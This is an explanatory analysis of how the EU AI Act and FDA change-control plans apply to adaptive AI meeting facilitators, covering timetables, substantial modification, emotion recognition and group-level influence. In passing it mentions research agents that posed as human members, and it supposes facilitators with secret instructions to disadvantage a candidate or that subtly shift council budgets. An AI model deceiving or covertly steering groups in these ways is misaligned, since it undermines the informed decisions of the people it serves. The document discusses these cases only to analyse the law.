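The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the main law that deals directly with AI systems that change after release. It distinguishes a provider, which puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, from a deployer, which uses it professionally. If a company sells a facilitator to a council, the company is the provider and the council is the deployer. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those intended for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment.

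In July 2026, the EU postponed those duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the reasons, which include delays in preparing technical standards and national assessment arrangements. The amended text on EUR-Lex produces this timetable:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans, including those on harmful manipulation and on emotion recognition at work |
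| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In October 2026, a facilitator in a hiring panel therefore has to comply with the bans and the transparency duties, but not yet with the high-risk duties. If a provider releases a high-risk system before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly, unless the system is intended for public authorities. The amended Act doesn't specify whether changes that a system learns count as changes to its design. A provider could release a facilitator in November 2027, let it rewrite its own prompt for years, and argue that the rewriting was always part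 of the design.

### How the Act treats adaptation

The Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity*). Because of the word "may", the definition also covers systems that never change. Two other provisions deal with high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release.

Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for future operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and address any loops that remain. The provision sets no numerical limit or test.

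Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, when the system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

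Suppose a provider documents that its facilitator may set its threshold for speaking anywhere from 65 to 75, and tests it across that range. A move to 72 needs no new assessment, but a move to 85 was not planned, so the provider has to assess whether it affects compliance, for example by leaving quiet members out.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to draw the first assessment. A broad one leaves room for later changes, but a plan that allowed almost anything would make the exemption meaningless. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, wants the Commission to publish examples of changes that do and do not count. (Microsoft, which sells a meeting facilitator, is among the companies that supported the series, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the paper.)

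### Whether a fixed model continues to learn

It is unclear under the Act whether a system with fixed parameters counts as continuing to learn if it adapts through the transcript or stored notes.

The best clue is in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains continuing to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That could easily include a note that makes an assistant stop asking Carla for her view. But the same sentence refers to changes in "the algorithm", which suggests something closer to retraining. At least three readings are possible:

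| What counts as learning | Responding to the transcript | Notes kept for later meetings | Automatic retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model's parameters | No | No | Yes |
| Changes that last beyond the conversation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any automatic change in behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the first reading, a provider could avoid Article 15(4) by storing what its system learns as text. That would be odd, because a note about Carla can bias future meetings as surely as a change in parameters can. The third reading would make nearly every chatbot a system that continues to learn, because chatbots respond to what people have just written. The second reading seems the most sensible, but no final guideline or court ruling has settled the question.

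The choice of reading matters less for Article 43(4) than for feedback loops, because the general definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes the provider foresaw. On the second reading, a facilitator with no memory falls outside Article 15(4), even if its summaries create a feedback loop during the meeting. The provider would then have to deal with that loop only if the system is high-risk, under the Act's general duties on risk management and accuracy.

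### Three cases

The following table applies the Act to three uses, and several of the answers are uncertain.

| | Facilitator in a hiring panel | Facilitator in a citizens' assembly | System that reads emotion from voices in a staff meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk list | Probably covered if sold for hiring | Probably not covered | Covered if an exception to the ban applies |
| Ban on manipulation | Unlikely to cover ordinary facilitation | Unlikely to cover ordinary facilitation | Possible, but the emotion ban is simpler to apply |
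| Ban on emotion recognition at work | Irrelevant unless it analyses voices or faces | Probably irrelevant, though officials present are at work | Prohibits it, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Required from December 2027 if high-risk | Probably not required | Required if an exception applies, from December 2027 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Tell members that it is an AI | The same, and possibly label published text | Does not make a banned use lawful |

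Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, including evaluating candidates. A provider would have a weak case if it argued that its hiring-panel facilitator only manages the conversation and leaves the choice to people. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a human makes the final one. These guidelines are a draft and will not be binding when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

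The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision (Skadden, *AI Act Update*, 2026). A tool that only keeps time would probably qualify. The facilitator in the hiring experiment would have difficulty qualifying, because it posted counts of each candidate's exceptional ratings and argued for neglected candidates. Its provider's best selling point, the rise in correct decisions, is also evidence that the product influences outcomes. The exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people, and a running evaluation of each candidate might count as profiling.

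A general assistant in the panel's chat is harder to classify. Classification normally depends on the system's intended purpose, which is determined by what the provider says in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). A company that turns a general assistant into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE finds the classification less clear when HR staff only use such an assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Largely the same uncertainty applies when a panel lets its usual Slack assistant summarise the discussion.

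If the facilitator is high-risk, Article 14 requires that people be able to understand its limits, watch for their own over-reliance on it, disregard its output and stop it. The employer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not require them to be outside the discussion, so an employer could appoint the chair, whom the system also influences.

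Article 50 already requires the provider to make sure that members know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A commercial platform therefore could not do what researchers did with their contrarian agents, which posed as human members. But Article 50 does not give members a right to see the system's instructions.

For a system used by a citizens' assembly, the closest entry in Annex III covers systems intended to influence "the outcome of an election or referendum", as quoted in EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked*, or how people vote in one. An assembly's vote on a bus route is neither an election nor a referendum. It is less clear whether the entry applies if the assembly writes advice that officials send to every voter before a referendum. Even then, the provider could say that it intended the system to help the assembly deliberate, not to influence the public vote.

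A facilitator used by hundreds of residents could therefore face lighter duties than one that helps three people fill a job. Articles 14 and 15(4) would not apply, even if the system learned from every assembly. The transparency duties would still apply. If the council publishes AI-written text to inform people about a matter of public interest, it must disclose that AI wrote it, unless someone has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. A council that checked and adopted the assembly's AI-drafted statement could publish it without a label.

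The ban on manipulation covers both of these cases in principle, and it protects groups as well as individuals. It applies when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An honest summary that happens to anchor people on a number would be very hard to fit into this definition. A facilitator with secret instructions to make one candidate look weak fits much better, although a regulator would still have to decide whether losing the job was significant harm.

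The law is clearest for the staff meeting. A system that infers from Carla's voice that she is anxious, so that it can be gentler when inviting her to speak, is illegal in an EU workplace despite its kind purpose. The exception for medical or safety reasons would not normally cover a facilitator. Telling staff about the system or getting their consent does not make it legal.

The limits of the ban are less clear. According to the Act's recitals, detecting a raised voice is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Analysing the mood of typed messages is probably outside the ban too, because the Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. A model that takes in audio directly is harder to judge, because it might respond to an anxious voice without producing an emotion score,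 and an inspector would struggle to show that it had inferred an emotion.

Some duties still apply without the voice analysis. If the system records how much each employee contributes and a manager uses the figures to judge performance, it probably falls under the Annex III entry on monitoring and evaluating workers.

### Influence that harms nobody in particular

Suppose a facilitator leads 100 councils, each dividing €1 million, to give parks 5.5 percentage points less than they otherwise would. This imagined shift is as large as the biggest average shift in the charity experiment. Parks would lose €55,000 from each council and €5.5 million in total. Yet every council could defend its own budget, and nobody in the meetings would have suffered an obvious injury.

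The Act barely addresses this. The ban on manipulation can cover harm to a group, but a regulator would also need to find that the system used a forbidden technique and that the harm was significant. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, which is more useful to a rejected job applicant than to a resident whose park gets slightly less money. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a breach, even if it didn't harm them personally, but in this case there may be no breach.

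The Act does not require anyone to compare councils that used the system with councils that did not. Residents can vote out a council whose choices they dislike, but they can't respond to a shift that nobody has measured. This does not mean that every influence on a group should be illegal.

The 2026 amendments add Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers of systems that are not high-risk to process sensitive data in order to find and correct certain biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A council might rely on this to check whether summaries leave out an ethnic minority's views. But the conditions are strict. The bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The article also creates no duty to look for bias.

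The duty to monitor the performance of high-risk systems after release may offer a better opportunity. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. It could recommend that providers compare group decisions with those of a control arm, at least if they have enough customers to make the comparison informative.

### Plans for change in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way of approving changes in advance. In 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to accept predetermined change control plans for medical devices, and the agency finalised guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can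 make those changes without a new submission, though changes outside the plan may need one.

For example, a company might plan to retrain its tumour-detection software on scans from new hospitals, and to release an update only if the updated software still finds a set percentage of the tumours in a fixed test collection. Article 43(4) of the AI Act takes the same approach. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas under the AI Act the provider of a high-risk hiring system would normally carry out its own conformity assessment.

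Much of the format would also work for an AI facilitator. A provider could list the settings that may change, the range for each, the tests an update must pass and the version to restore if it fails. The provider could allow notes about a team's procedures but forbid notes about whom a member usually agrees with. The FDA's guidance also allows for changes that differ between sites, which would suit an assistant that adapts separately to each team.

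The testing would be much harder to transfer. A biopsy can show whether a scan contained a tumour, but hiring decisions seldom have an equivalent check. Replaying old transcripts is also only a partial test, because a group's later messages depend on what the facilitator has written, whereas a scan stays the same whichever version of the software analyses it.

Testing each update live would require many groups. Suppose the current version leads 56.5% of groups to the correct choice, as in the hiring experiment, and an update must not lower that rate by ten percentage points or more. If the test must have only a 5% chance of passing an update that is ten points worse, and an 80% chance of passing one that is just as good, the provider would need about 300 groups for the current version and 300 for the update. A plan that allowed monthly updates could require more than 7,000 test groups a year,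 so providers would have to make fewer changes or rely on weaker tests.

Even a good change plan may not account for effects on other systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert staff afterwards. An update to the first follows its approved plan and improves its accuracy for elderly patients, but the second may now perform worse because it receives scores unlike those its makers tested it on. Something similar could happen in a meeting if a better speech recogniser changed the word counts that a facilitator uses to identify quiet members. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, for classification, the Commission's draft guidelines would treat linked systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A change plan for a facilitator would need to cover the linked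 systems and require new tests when any of them changed.
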